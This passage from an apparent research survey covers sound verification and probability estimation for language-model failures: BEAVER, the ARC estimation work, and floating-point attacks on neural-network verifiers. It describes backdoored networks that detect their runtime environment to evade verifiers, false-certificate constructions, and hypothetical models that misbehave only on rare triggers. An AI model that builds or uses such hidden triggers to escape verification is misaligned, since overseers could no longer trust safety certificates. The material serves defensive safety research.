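| 1 | (start) | "4821…", violation, 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | "Sorry" | "Sorry", harmless, 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| 3 | "It's" | "It's 4821…", violation, 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The open probability always equals the gap between the bounds. Three passes are enough to prove that the model reveals the code more than 10% of the time.

A real tree is too large to work through completely. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^165 possible texts of 32 tokens. Earlier work had already summed part of the tree. In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) followed only the most probable continuations and added the probabilities of the sequences they found. The sum is a lower bound on the probability of the event in question. A proof needs this one-sided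 error, but they counted it as a drawback because they wanted an estimate, and an estimate that is always too low is biased.

The probability that an analysis discards matters just as much. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, keep only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a chosen total probability, and collect the rest in end states. A standard model checker then computes exactly how likely the reduced tree is to produce, for example, biased text. For the original model this is only a lower bound, since the discarded texts may be biased too. Counting them all as biased would give an upper bound, but a loose one. If every step keeps exactly 90% of the probability, the end states hold about 65% of it after ten tokens.

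### How BEAVER searches the tree

Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, keep both bounds and decide which branch to extend next. Their program, first published in December 2025 and since revised, stores the explored texts in a tree. The ends of its branches, called the frontier, are either complete responses that the program has judged or texts that are still open. It repeats these steps:

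1. Take the open text with the highest probability.
2. If it is a complete response, run the oracle on it and add its probability to the violating or the harmless total.
3. Otherwise, run one forward pass and replace the text with all its one-token continuations, which are now open.
4. Stop when no open text has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when the budget of forward passes runs out.

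The violating total is the lower bound on p, and 1 minus the harmless total is the upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues bound the satisfaction probability, 1 − p, so 1 minus their upper bound is the lower bound here.

The bounds can only tighten as the program runs. A forward pass divides a text's probability among its continuations, which leaves both totals unchanged. A verdict adds the text's probability to one of the totals, and nothing is subtracted from either. The interval is therefore sound whenever the program stops.

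To save memory, BEAVER keeps at most the 500 most probable tokens at each step and limits the size of the frontier. Everything it drops remains permanently unresolved, which widens the interval but keeps it sound. The dropped probability averaged between 0.15% and 2.4%, depending on the task.

Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no verifier that extends one text per forward pass can reach the tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Every such verifier has to extend all the incomplete texts with probability above ε, because any it skipped would still be open. BEAVER extends only these, since it takes texts in falling order of probability and stops at ε. It can reach them all this way because a text is never more probable than its beginnings. Fewer than 1/ε texts of any given length can have a probability above ε, so for responses of 32 tokens and ε = 0.001, BEAVER needs fewer than 32,000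 passes.

The theorem is about the most probable open text, not the gap. Suppose one open text has a probability of 0.10 and splits evenly into a thousand continuations, while another has a probability of 0.09 and is certain to end at the next token. BEAVER extends the first, which barely narrows the gap, although extending the second would narrow it by 0.09. No program can determine this before running the passes, so extending the most probable text first is a sensible rule, but it doesn't guarantee the narrowest interval for a given budget.

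More computation narrows the interval slowly. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, Wadhwa and colleagues lowered ε in two tenfold steps and averaged the results over 300 prompts that ask for computer code:

| ε | Forward passes per prompt | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 219 | 0.393 |
| 0.001 | 1,161 | 0.247 |
| 0.0001 | 6,126 | 0.153 |

### Five models on three tasks

The main experiments cover five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. There are 300 prompts for each of three tasks:

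- **Privacy:** a response violates the property if it contains an e-mail address from a public collection of messages from the company Enron. Responses have at most 16 tokens.
- **Insecure code:** the model continues a program in C or C++, and a set of fixed rules looks for insecure patterns. Responses have at most 32 tokens.
- **Toxicity:** the model finishes a sentence, and a classifier called Detoxify scores the text after every token. A score of 0.5 or more at any point is a violation. Responses have at most 32 tokens.

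Each prompt also contains instructions that press the model to comply, so the results describe behaviour under attack, not ordinary use. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if p is above 10% and safe otherwise. A prompt remains unclassified if the bounds don't show whether p is above 10%.

They compared BEAVER with a sampling verifier, which draws complete responses at random. Both had the same maximum budget, 2,500 forward passes per prompt for code and toxicity. The table gives the toxicity results, with the bounds on p averaged over the 300 prompts.

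| Model | BEAVER's bounds on p | Sampling verifier's bounds on p | Open prompts, BEAVER | Open prompts, sampling verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2–31.6% | 0.3–34.6% | 104 | 158 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.4–43.4% | 0.4–44.8% | 133 | 232 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.6–99.6% | 2.3–99.8% | 38 | 268 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.3–96.9% | 4.6–98.0% | 18 | 248 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.3–97.8% | 2.8–98.9% | 20 | 266 |

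For Gemma-3-12B, the paper reports bounds on the satisfaction probability of [0.031, 0.317] from BEAVER and [0.020, 0.954] from the sampling verifier. BEAVER proved 281 prompts risky using 595 forward passes per prompt, while the sampling verifier proved 52 risky using 2,166 per prompt.

The difference was much smaller on the other tasks. For code, BEAVER proved about 1.2 times as many prompts risky as the sampling verifier did, with about two thirds of the passes. For privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but BEAVER needed 15 to 26 passes per prompt, while the sampling verifier needed 236 to 264. An e-mail address is short and a few answers have most of the probability, so random draws keep returning the same ones.

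### Random draws can give sound bounds

The sampling verifier's intervals are wide, but they are as sound as BEAVER's. For each new response the verifier draws, it calculates the exact probability, runs the oracle, and adds the probability to the violating or the harmless total, rather than counting how often violations occur. The draws are random, so two runs may give different intervals, but both contain p.

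In the door-code example, suppose the first three draws are all "Sorry". The verifier adds the probability of "Sorry", 0.63, to the harmless total once and ignores the repeats, so p is certainly at most 0.37. Someone who only counts the three harmless draws gets a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.63 on p.

Soundness therefore depends on what a method computes, not on whether it uses randomness. PT-LiRPA also samples, but its bounds may fail for inputs it didn't sample.

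Drawing the same response again takes forward passes but doesn't tighten the bounds. *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models* (Shi, Bieber and Sutton, 2020) describes a way to avoid repeats. The program keeps a tree of the sampled texts and subtracts each response's probability from every branch along its path. Suppose the first draw is the response "Sorry", which has probability 0.63. The unsampled probability of the "Sorry" branch falls from 0.70 to 0.07, and that of the whole tree falls from 1 to 0.37. The chance that the next response begins with "Sorry" is therefore 19%, down from 70%. The 0.37 left in the tree equals the gap between the sound bounds.

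Repeats can't explain the large difference on toxicity, where responses vary more. A more likely cause is that BEAVER stops at the first toxic token and counts the whole branch as a violation, as the example did with "4821". The sampling verifier counts only the one complete response it drew, which may have a tiny probability.

An experiment with random selection supports this. Wadhwa and colleagues had BEAVER choose the next branch at random, in proportion to its probability, and changed nothing else. On Gemma-3-12B, this version proved about as many prompts risky as the original (283 versus 281) but took 1,417 passes per prompt instead of 595.

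### Proving harm but never safety

Nazeri and colleagues search the same kind of tree but bound p only from below. Their program prioritises branches that seem likely to become harmful, based partly on the model's internal activations. If these predictions are poor, the search finds fewer violations, but the bound is still sound because each violation counts with its exact probability and the total can't exceed p. The lower bound can prove that a prompt is unsafe. The program can't prove that a prompt is safe, because it never adds up the probabilities of harmless responses and so has no upper bound below 1.

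The paper's lower bound never falls, because more search can only add violations to it. By contrast, the Clopper–Pearson interval in the paper's example with two temperatures jumped when harmful answers appeared.

The method is meant for harmful answers too rare to find by sampling. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B generated 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0, restricted to the ten most probable tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling found no harmful answer, which gave a 95% interval for p from 0 to 5.2%. With the same budget, the search gave a proven lower bound on p of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one answer in 2.4 million. Together, the two results leave p uncertain by a factor of more than 100,000. The lower bound proves that the model can give answers the oracle counts as harmful, but not that such answers are rare.

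Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of this method and ran it on 50 prompts per task, with a budget based on the passes BEAVER had used. For toxicity on Gemma-3-12B, their version proved 20 prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. On the code task, their version proved 12 and 13 prompts risky for the two models tested, while BEAVER proved 19 and 18.

The comparison suits BEAVER because the question was whether p exceeds 10%. To find violations with a probability near 10⁻⁷, BEAVER would have to reduce ε tenfold four more times. Each tenfold reduction multiplied the number of passes by five to seven in the tests on Qwen3-4B, so at that rate the search would take roughly 600 to 2,400 times as long. A search directed towards harmful branches can reach such violations much sooner.

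### What the bounds depend on

All these bounds apply to the property that the oracle defines. If Detoxify misses a toxic sentence, the sentence counts as harmless, and the proof is still correct for that property. In an earlier experiment with 318 prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues raised the score at which a text counts as toxic from 0.4 to 0.8, and the number of prompts proved risky for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. In the code task, BEAVER stops at the first insecure line and counts every continuation as a violation. This is sound only if no later text can make the rules accept the code, which Wadhwa and colleagues assume.

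The length limit is harder to relax. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures how widely a model's text branches. Its branching factor B is the effective number of choices per token, so a response of N tokens has about B^N effective versions. With B = 1.2, that is about 18 versions for 16 tokens, 340 for 32 tokens, and 6 × 10²³ for 300 tokens. The paper reports that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant reduces B by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, which makes assistants easier to verify than raw models. B also tends to fall as a response gets longer, but long answers still have too many versions to verify unless B gets very close to 1.

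BEAVER's experiments count a response as complete once it reaches 16 or 32 tokens, so the bound doesn't cover anything harmful after that point. Short refusals can also be difficult, because a model can phrase a refusal in many ways. Each phrasing may have a probability below ε, in which case the program never adds it to the harmless total.

The bounds also hold only for one way of drawing tokens. The main results are for temperature 1, where the model uses its probabilities as they are. A lower temperature, or a rule that excludes improbable tokens, changes the probability of every response. Wadhwa and colleagues repeated the code task on Qwen3-4B with other settings:

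| Setting | Risky | Safe | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 103 | 53 | 144 |
| Temperature 0.7, at most 20 tokens to choose from | 102 | 189 | 9 |
| Always the most probable token | 85 | 215 | 0 |

In the last row, the model has only one possible response to each prompt, so p is either 0 or 1. Developers who always use the same settings can verify those settings directly, usually with less computation.

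Finally, the program needs access to the next-token probabilities. This rules out most outside tests of models that companies offer only through an interface, though the companies can run the tests themselves.

### From one prompt to many

If p(x) is the violation probability of prompt x, the worst-case quantity M is the largest p(x) over all allowed prompts. Any lower bound on p(x) is also a lower bound on M, so proving that p(x) is at least 0.9 for one prompt proves that M is at least 0.9. An upper bound on p(x) for only some of the allowed prompts doesn't limit M, because even if a verifier proves 300 prompts safe, another could have a violation probability of 1. No method here gives an upper bound on M.

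Sampling prompts is a way to estimate how common risky prompts are in a stated distribution, which is a different problem from bounding the model's output distribution soundly. *Lumos* (2025) describes the usual statistical certificate, a Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate over randomly drawn prompts. This interval can't distinguish a model that fails 10% of the time on every prompt from one that always fails on a tenth of the prompts.

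BEAVER can distinguish them, because it bounds p for each sampled prompt separately. Wadhwa and colleagues combined ordinary requests with thousands of automatically assembled instructions that press the model to comply, and drew their 300 prompts per task from these combinations. They then computed a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of prompts proved risky. The verdict on each prompt is a proof, and only the step from 300 prompts to the whole distribution is statistical. With 95% confidence, at least this share of each distribution is risky:

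| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 29.0% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5% | 27.1% | 25.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2% | 34.4% | 83.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6% | 33.4% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 45.9% | 89.5% |

The upper ends of these intervals limit only the share of prompts that BEAVER would prove risky. For toxicity on Qwen3-4B, the interval runs from 13.8% to 22.8%, but many of the 104 open prompts may be risky too. To limit the true share from above, we have to use the 142 prompts proved safe. From these, we can infer that at least about 42% of the distribution is safe, so the risky share lies between 14% and 58%, with 95% confidence for both limits together.

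The distributions are also small, with 4,096 to 10,000 prompts each. BEAVER averaged about 4.2 seconds per toxicity prompt with 32 prompts running at once, so it could check all 5,000 in about six hours. Checking them all would remove the statistical step for this list, but the result still wouldn't cover requests or instructions outside it.

Reasoning models need a similar combination, because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and no program can check every possible chain. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the answer that follows each chain. In 164 of the 500 chains that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote for the code task, the drafted code passed the security rules. After 80 of these, BEAVER still proved the answer risky. In the cases the researchers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line, and the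 answer added it. Someone who reads only the reasoning would miss the risk, but these cases don't show that the model abandoned a secure plan.

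## Does knowing how a network computes improve proofs and estimates?

BEAVER uses a model's next-token probabilities and would work the same way whatever produced them. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN also use the weights, but they apply the same general rules to every network. Researchers who know which method a particular network has learned can write a proof specific to it, which may need far less computation. They can also use the weights to estimate a network's average behaviour without running it.

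### Proofs built on an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wrote such proofs for small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each transformer reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are few enough to check them all. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these models from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They then ran 102 proof strategies on the models, and repeated the work on 604 more models that read lists of other lengths.

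Each proof gives a sound lower bound on accuracy, the share of all inputs that the model gets right. This is equivalent to an upper bound on the violation probability when every input is equally likely, but it isn't a bound on the worst-case quantity M. A proven accuracy of 95%, for example, still allows wrong answers on about 840,000 of the 64⁴ inputs. To prove that no input fails, the bound would have to be above 1 − 1/64⁴.

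According to the explanation of these models, the single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each increase of 1, and copies the numbers it attends to into the output. For the input 50, 49, 49, 49, this weighting puts about 53% of the attention on the 50. The part of the network that bypasses the attention head has little effect.

The simplest proof uses none of this and just runs the model on every input. Another proof takes less computation because it uses the fact that the output is a sum of these separate parts. Gross and colleagues proved that a model must be right on a sequence if it is right on certain simpler ones. These have the same largest number and the same last number as the original, and contain at most one other value from it. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the number of possible values instead of the fourth power.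 The other 100 strategies avoid checking even these simpler sequences by bounding parts of the calculation separately and assuming the worst case for each.

The table gives averages over the 151 models, with the number of arithmetic operations rounded to a power of two in the original.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.31% |
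| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on one simplified part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than the full check, and its bound is less than 5 percentage points weaker. The next step reduces computation by a further factor of 16 but weakens the bound by a further 25 points.

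The averaging trick accounts for some of the dependence between terms that separate bounds ignore, as merging the last layers did for interval bounds. Suppose we need the minimum of f + g, where f = −10y, g = 10y + z, and both y and z are either 0 or 1. The true minimum is 0. Bounding f and g separately gives −10 + 0 = −10, because f is smallest at y = 1 and g at y = 0. But g depends mostly on y, so we can move its average over z, which is 10y + 0.5, into the first term. That term is now always 0.5, the remainder z − 0.5 is at least −0.5, and the bound is 0. In the table, this trick doubles the proven accuracy with the same amount of computation.

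### Why small errors add up

Gross and colleagues could not shorten the proofs much further because small unexplained errors add up. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices. One pattern in this product, that larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest, so replacing the product with this pattern causes little error. But when they simplified each of the four matrices separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof no longer guaranteed a useful level of accuracy.

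A proof has to assume that leftover errors reinforce each other unless it can rule this out. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 inputs, each with weight 0.01 or −0.01 and an error of size 1. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and the sum is off by about 1, but in the worst case they all add up and the sum is off by 100. A proof that treats three such layers one at a time therefore has to allow for an error of 100³ = 1,000,000, although the typical error is still about 1.

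Better explanations seem to help. Proofs that rely on the single attention pattern generally gave tighter bounds for models in which that pattern was more dominant, although dominance accounted for only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case. But Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why random errors cancel, and suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case instead of the worst.

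*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network. It cites two papers that used the method after the original work, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). The original compact-proof experiments cover only one-layer transformers without the ReLU-type layers that ordinary language models contain.

### Estimates read from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, is developing estimates for the typical case. Its main concern is failures too rare to appear in tests. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

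The spiked toy network shows how an average can come from the weights alone. If x is uniform between −1 and 1, the average of ReLU(x − c) is (1 − c)²/4 for any c in that range. The two terms of the plain network contribute 0.25 each. The three terms of the bump contribute

(2/w) [(0.7 + w)² − 2(0.7)² + (0.7 − w)²]/4 = w,

so the average output is 0.500001. This is only a millionth higher than without the bump, so it gives no hint that M is 2.3.

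This calculation is exact because the network has only one layer of ReLUs. In a deeper network, the average depends on how the neurons vary together, and tracking every dependence takes too long. ARC therefore uses the presumption of independence, which treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason they are related. The result is an estimate rather than a proof, because the presumption may be false, but it doesn't come from averaging samples.

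Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each of them holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Random testing would need around 10¹⁸ runs to measure this. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million runs but gives only a rough estimate, because each condition occurs on average once in a million runs.

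If the conditions are correlated, the estimate can be far too low. If the same inputs satisfy all three, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. Even if the second condition holds in only a tenth of the cases where the first does, and the third in a tenth of the cases where the first two do, the probability is 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the estimate. Without the presumption, we can prove only that the probability is at most 10⁻⁶, because the three conditions can't hold together more often than any one of them alone.

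Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. In the plain toy network, each of the two ReLUs is positive half the time, and when positive it is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they were independent, both would be positive a quarter of the time, and their sum would exceed the threshold of 1.5 in an eighth of those cases, giving a violation probability of 3.1%. The true probability is zero because the two are never positive together.

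### The matching sampling principle

ARC calls an estimate "mechanistic" if it doesn't rely on the assumption that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network takes 30 bits as input, and a simple argument from its weights gives an estimated average output of 0. The network then returns 1 on a hundred test inputs, so the sample average is 1. A mechanistic estimator adjusts its estimate only for those hundred inputs and returns 100/2³⁰, or about one in ten million. If the network always returns 1, the sample average is right and the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong, unless the estimator is also given an explanation of why the output is constant.

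The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that a suitable explanation always exists. It states that every network architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for any tolerance ε:

- the estimator takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network;
- its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² random samples would achieve;
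- it is mechanistic.

An explanation could satisfy this requirement trivially by stating the answer. ARC therefore adds a second input, the context, and requires the error to be small on average over random contexts. There are too many contexts for the explanation to list the answer for each one. A stronger version of the requirement also limits the time taken to find the explanation to a fixed multiple of the training time.

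Nobody has proved the principle, and it isn't fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". If true, it would guarantee only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling. ARC expects them to do much better on trained networks, because these contain more structure for an explanation to use, but that doesn't follow from the principle.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's most developed result is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which covers plain networks with random weights and several layers, each n neurons wide. The task is to estimate the average output of one particular network from its weights when the inputs come from a standard normal distribution.

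Their method describes the neurons in each layer by cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the averages, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure how far the values are from a joint normal distribution, for which they are all zero. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, goes through these steps:

1. Choose the highest order K to track, and write down the cumulants of the input: averages of 0, variances of 1, and 0 for everything else.
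2. At a weight matrix W, turn the averages μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix C into WCWᵀ. A similar exact rule covers the higher orders.
3. At the ReLUs, approximate each one by a sum of polynomials suited to its input distribution, and compute the cumulants of the outputs up to order K.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer, apply the last weight matrix, and return the averages.

For example, a first-layer neuron's input is exactly normal, and its variance is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is about 2 in these networks. After a ReLU, a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has an average of σ/√(2π), so this neuron's average output is about 0.56. The outputs are not normal, but each neuron in the next layer adds up n of them with random weights. Such sums get closer to normal as n grows, so the method suits wide networks.

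The error comes from step 3, which ignores everything above order K. The certificate for optical processors also cut off a series, but it had to bound the omitted terms, and that bound became enormous. Cumulant propagation instead treats its omitted terms as zero. Wu and colleagues can show that these terms are usually small in random networks. The researchers also had to handle terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as its variance, more carefully, because otherwise the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

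### Cost and accuracy compared with sampling

To reach a squared error of about ε², Monte Carlo sampling needs 1/ε² runs of about n² operations each, or n²/ε² in total, where n is the network's width. The best version of cumulant propagation needs about n/ε², so its advantage grows in proportion to the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions and squared errors ε² that shrink at least as fast as 1/n². The theorem leaves out constant factors, which get worse with depth, so it doesn't show how wide a network must be before cumulant propagation needs fewer operations than sampling.

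The tests used ReLU networks of width 256, with about 17 billion random samples per network to find the right answers. With four hidden layers, the best algorithms beat Monte Carlo across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, mostly by a factor of 10 to 100 and sometimes by more. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

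The advantage was larger for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU layer with a test of whether each value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a probability. They gave the algorithm about as much computation as N = 5,695 random samples need. At a probability 100 times below 1/N, or about 1.8 in a million, that many samples contain no instance of the event 99% of the time. Sampling's typical error is then ten times the true probability, worse than always guessing zero. The algorithm's relative error was under 30%, and it beat every other method they tried until the probability was nearly 10,000 times below 1/N.

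These figures are averages over random networks. If the average squared error is small, few random networks can have a large one, but a particular network may still be an exception, and the algorithm does not detect exceptions. Training or an attacker may also produce weights that are very unusual for a random network. In a trained network, higher-order cumulants that the method ignores can become important, according to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. Wu and colleagues used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

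The comparison also counts arithmetic operations, not running time. ARC acknowledges that its programs often take longer than Monte Carlo to reach the same accuracy, because it has not seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a contest to find better ways to estimate a random network's average output. Entrants submit a program that reads the network's weights and produces an estimate within a fixed computing budget. ARC admits in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its own methods break down as networks get deeper. It allowed entries of any kind, including sampling, but expected the best ones not to use sampling.

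AIcrowd scheduled the final results for 1 October 2026, based on networks that no entrant had seen. Figures from the first phase, which ended in July, don't settle who won. According to the participant jamesrahenry, the networks had 32 layers of 256 neurons. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) documents an entry that scored 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference. Part of the improvement came from a bonus for using less computation, and the squared error was 2.7 times lower. The program used the same carefully spaced set of inputs for every network, a method closer to sampling than to cumulant propagation.

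This shows that running a network on well-chosen inputs can beat random sampling, but not that it beats the best mechanistic method. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a post on the contest forum, mentions an entrant who looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own. Nearly all of those 864 had no published description.

### Objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi, a former researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), doubts that the approach can work for real models. ARC recommends his criticisms to readers in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*. In *Low Probability Estimation*, one of three posts on the subject, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. If each property appears in 2 of every 10,000 prompts and the three are independent, all three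 appear together in 8 of every trillion. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones, and the model's weights may not contain this fact about its users.

ARC's usual reply was that an estimator needs to know only as much about such correlations as the model does. Matolcsi writes that after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what this means. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a clearer answer, proposing to learn the distribution of inputs from samples and apply mechanistic methods only to the model. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look safe in tests, while nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. An estimator could then account for the correlation between unkind and untrue prompts if the combination is common enough to measure. This approach wouldn't help with combinations too rare to appear in the data,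 and ARC has done little concrete work on the problem.

Matolcsi also notes that ARC's first method for language models, which Wu and Hilton tested, did worse than importance sampling. That objection is weaker now, since Parulekar and Liu found the opposite ranking using a different scoring rule, and cumulant propagation has since beaten sampling on random networks. His doubts about scale remain. His test case is estimating the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with a threat to kill the user. He considers a reliable estimate impossible because so many different stories could lead to that ending.

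Another objection applies even to a perfect estimate. A model could behave well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factorised. Any input distribution that testers can write down today gives those factors an astronomically small probability, so a correct estimate of the risk would be close to zero, but M would be as large as if the trigger were common. Matolcsi reports that ARC accepts this and expects to need more sophisticated methods, but he knows of no proposed solution.

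ARC argues that when the presumption of independence fails, there must be a structural reason, which someone could give the estimator as advice. ARC plans to collect this advice by watching the network during training, since the structure may be too hard to recover from the finished weights. ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate, and that continued failure on simple cases would be a serious warning sign.

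## Can a sound certificate be wrong about the deployed model?

Unlike ARC's estimates, a proof doesn't depend on a presumption of independence. But it is a statement about a mathematical function, while users deal with a program running on a machine. A certificate is right about the deployed model only if four assumptions hold:

- Rounding doesn't change the conclusion, either in the verifier's calculation or in the model's.
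- The verifier's code correctly carries out the method that its designers proved sound.
- The deployed model is the one that the verifier analysed, with the same weights, input processing and software.
- The property, as written down, rules out the behaviour that people want to rule out.

### A sum that depends on its order

Most models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 of them, so just above 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can store only even numbers. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a number halfway between two storable ones, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. Therefore

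(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

The same effect can break a certificate. Suppose we add four constants to the plain toy network f:

h(x) = f(x) + 0.25 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ − 0.25.

In exact arithmetic the constants cancel, so M is still 1 and linear relaxation still proves U = 1, below the threshold of 1.5. But a 32-bit program that adds from left to right at x = 1 gets 16,777,217.25 after the third term and rounds it to 16,777,218. Subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 2, and the output is 1.75. The same happens for every x above 0.75 or below −0.75, which is a quarter of the range. Ten runs of the deployed program on random inputs would find a violation with 94% probability, even though the proof about h is correct.

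### The first false certificates

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced false certificates for trained image classifiers without changing the weights. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, and searched in three steps:

1. Darken a picture until the verifier only just reports it as robust.
2. Use the verifier to find a permitted change that reduces the right class's lead almost to zero.
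3. Add random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, keeping those that reduce the lead further, until the real program mislabels the picture.

The last step works because rounding makes the lead fluctuate by more than the small amount that remains. The software library PyTorch can compute the same layer in several ways, and each rounds differently. Jia and Rinard ran a separate search on each of five implementations and found false certificates for all of them. They also showed that someone who can choose the weights can make CROWN give wrong results.

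Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network with a back door that MIPVerify missed completely. Their attack caused rounding errors in the optimisation solver that MIPVerify relies on. Szász and colleagues later tried the attack on other verifiers and found that it fooled only those that use such a solver.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

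Szász and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would give in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can give. Verifying in higher precision helps only with theoretical soundness. For the network h, exact arithmetic gives U = 1, which is wrong for the 32-bit program.

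They proved that interval bounds are practically sound if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition as the deployed program. For h, the upper limit is then 1.75. This guarantee doesn't apply if the order is unknown or varies, as it can on a GPU that adds many numbers in parallel. Checking every order is impractical for long sums, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst one is NP-hard.

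One test of existing verifiers added small detectors to an MNIST classifier. Each detector computes a sum like the one in h, whose result depends on the precision or the order of addition. If the result indicates that the program is running in the chosen environment, the network gives wrong labels, and accuracy falls from 98.11% to 0.11%. In PyTorch on a GPU, one of these networks failed when it processed images one at a time but worked normally in batches of ten.

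The experiment covered eight verifiers in ten configurations, including MIPVerify, β-CROWN and DeepPoly. All ten configurations detected the easiest order-based back door, but all ten missed the hardest one and the precision-based one. The hardest back door stayed inactive in all eight environments tested, so the certificates happened to be right for those environments. But the verifiers had not checked the environment, and the precision-based back door did become active.

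### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

These networks were designed to deceive, but Murray also looked at ordinary ones, using a Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues. That certifier calculates in exact fractions, and its code has a machine-checked proof of correctness, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

Murray found false certificates for all three networks tested, but only when the permitted change had an overall length between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual sizes, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a gradient search found no false certificates for any test picture. Rounding errors in these networks are tiny, and most pictures pass the check by a wide margin.

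Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the next layer, much as h adds and subtracts 2²⁴. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. The search showed that at least 24 of those certificates were wrong. After a similar change to the CIFAR-10 network, it showed that at least 370 certificates, or 7.9%, were wrong.

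So rounding is a small risk for a developer who trains and verifies a network in good faith, but a serious one for a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept someone else's network.

### Repairs and what they cost

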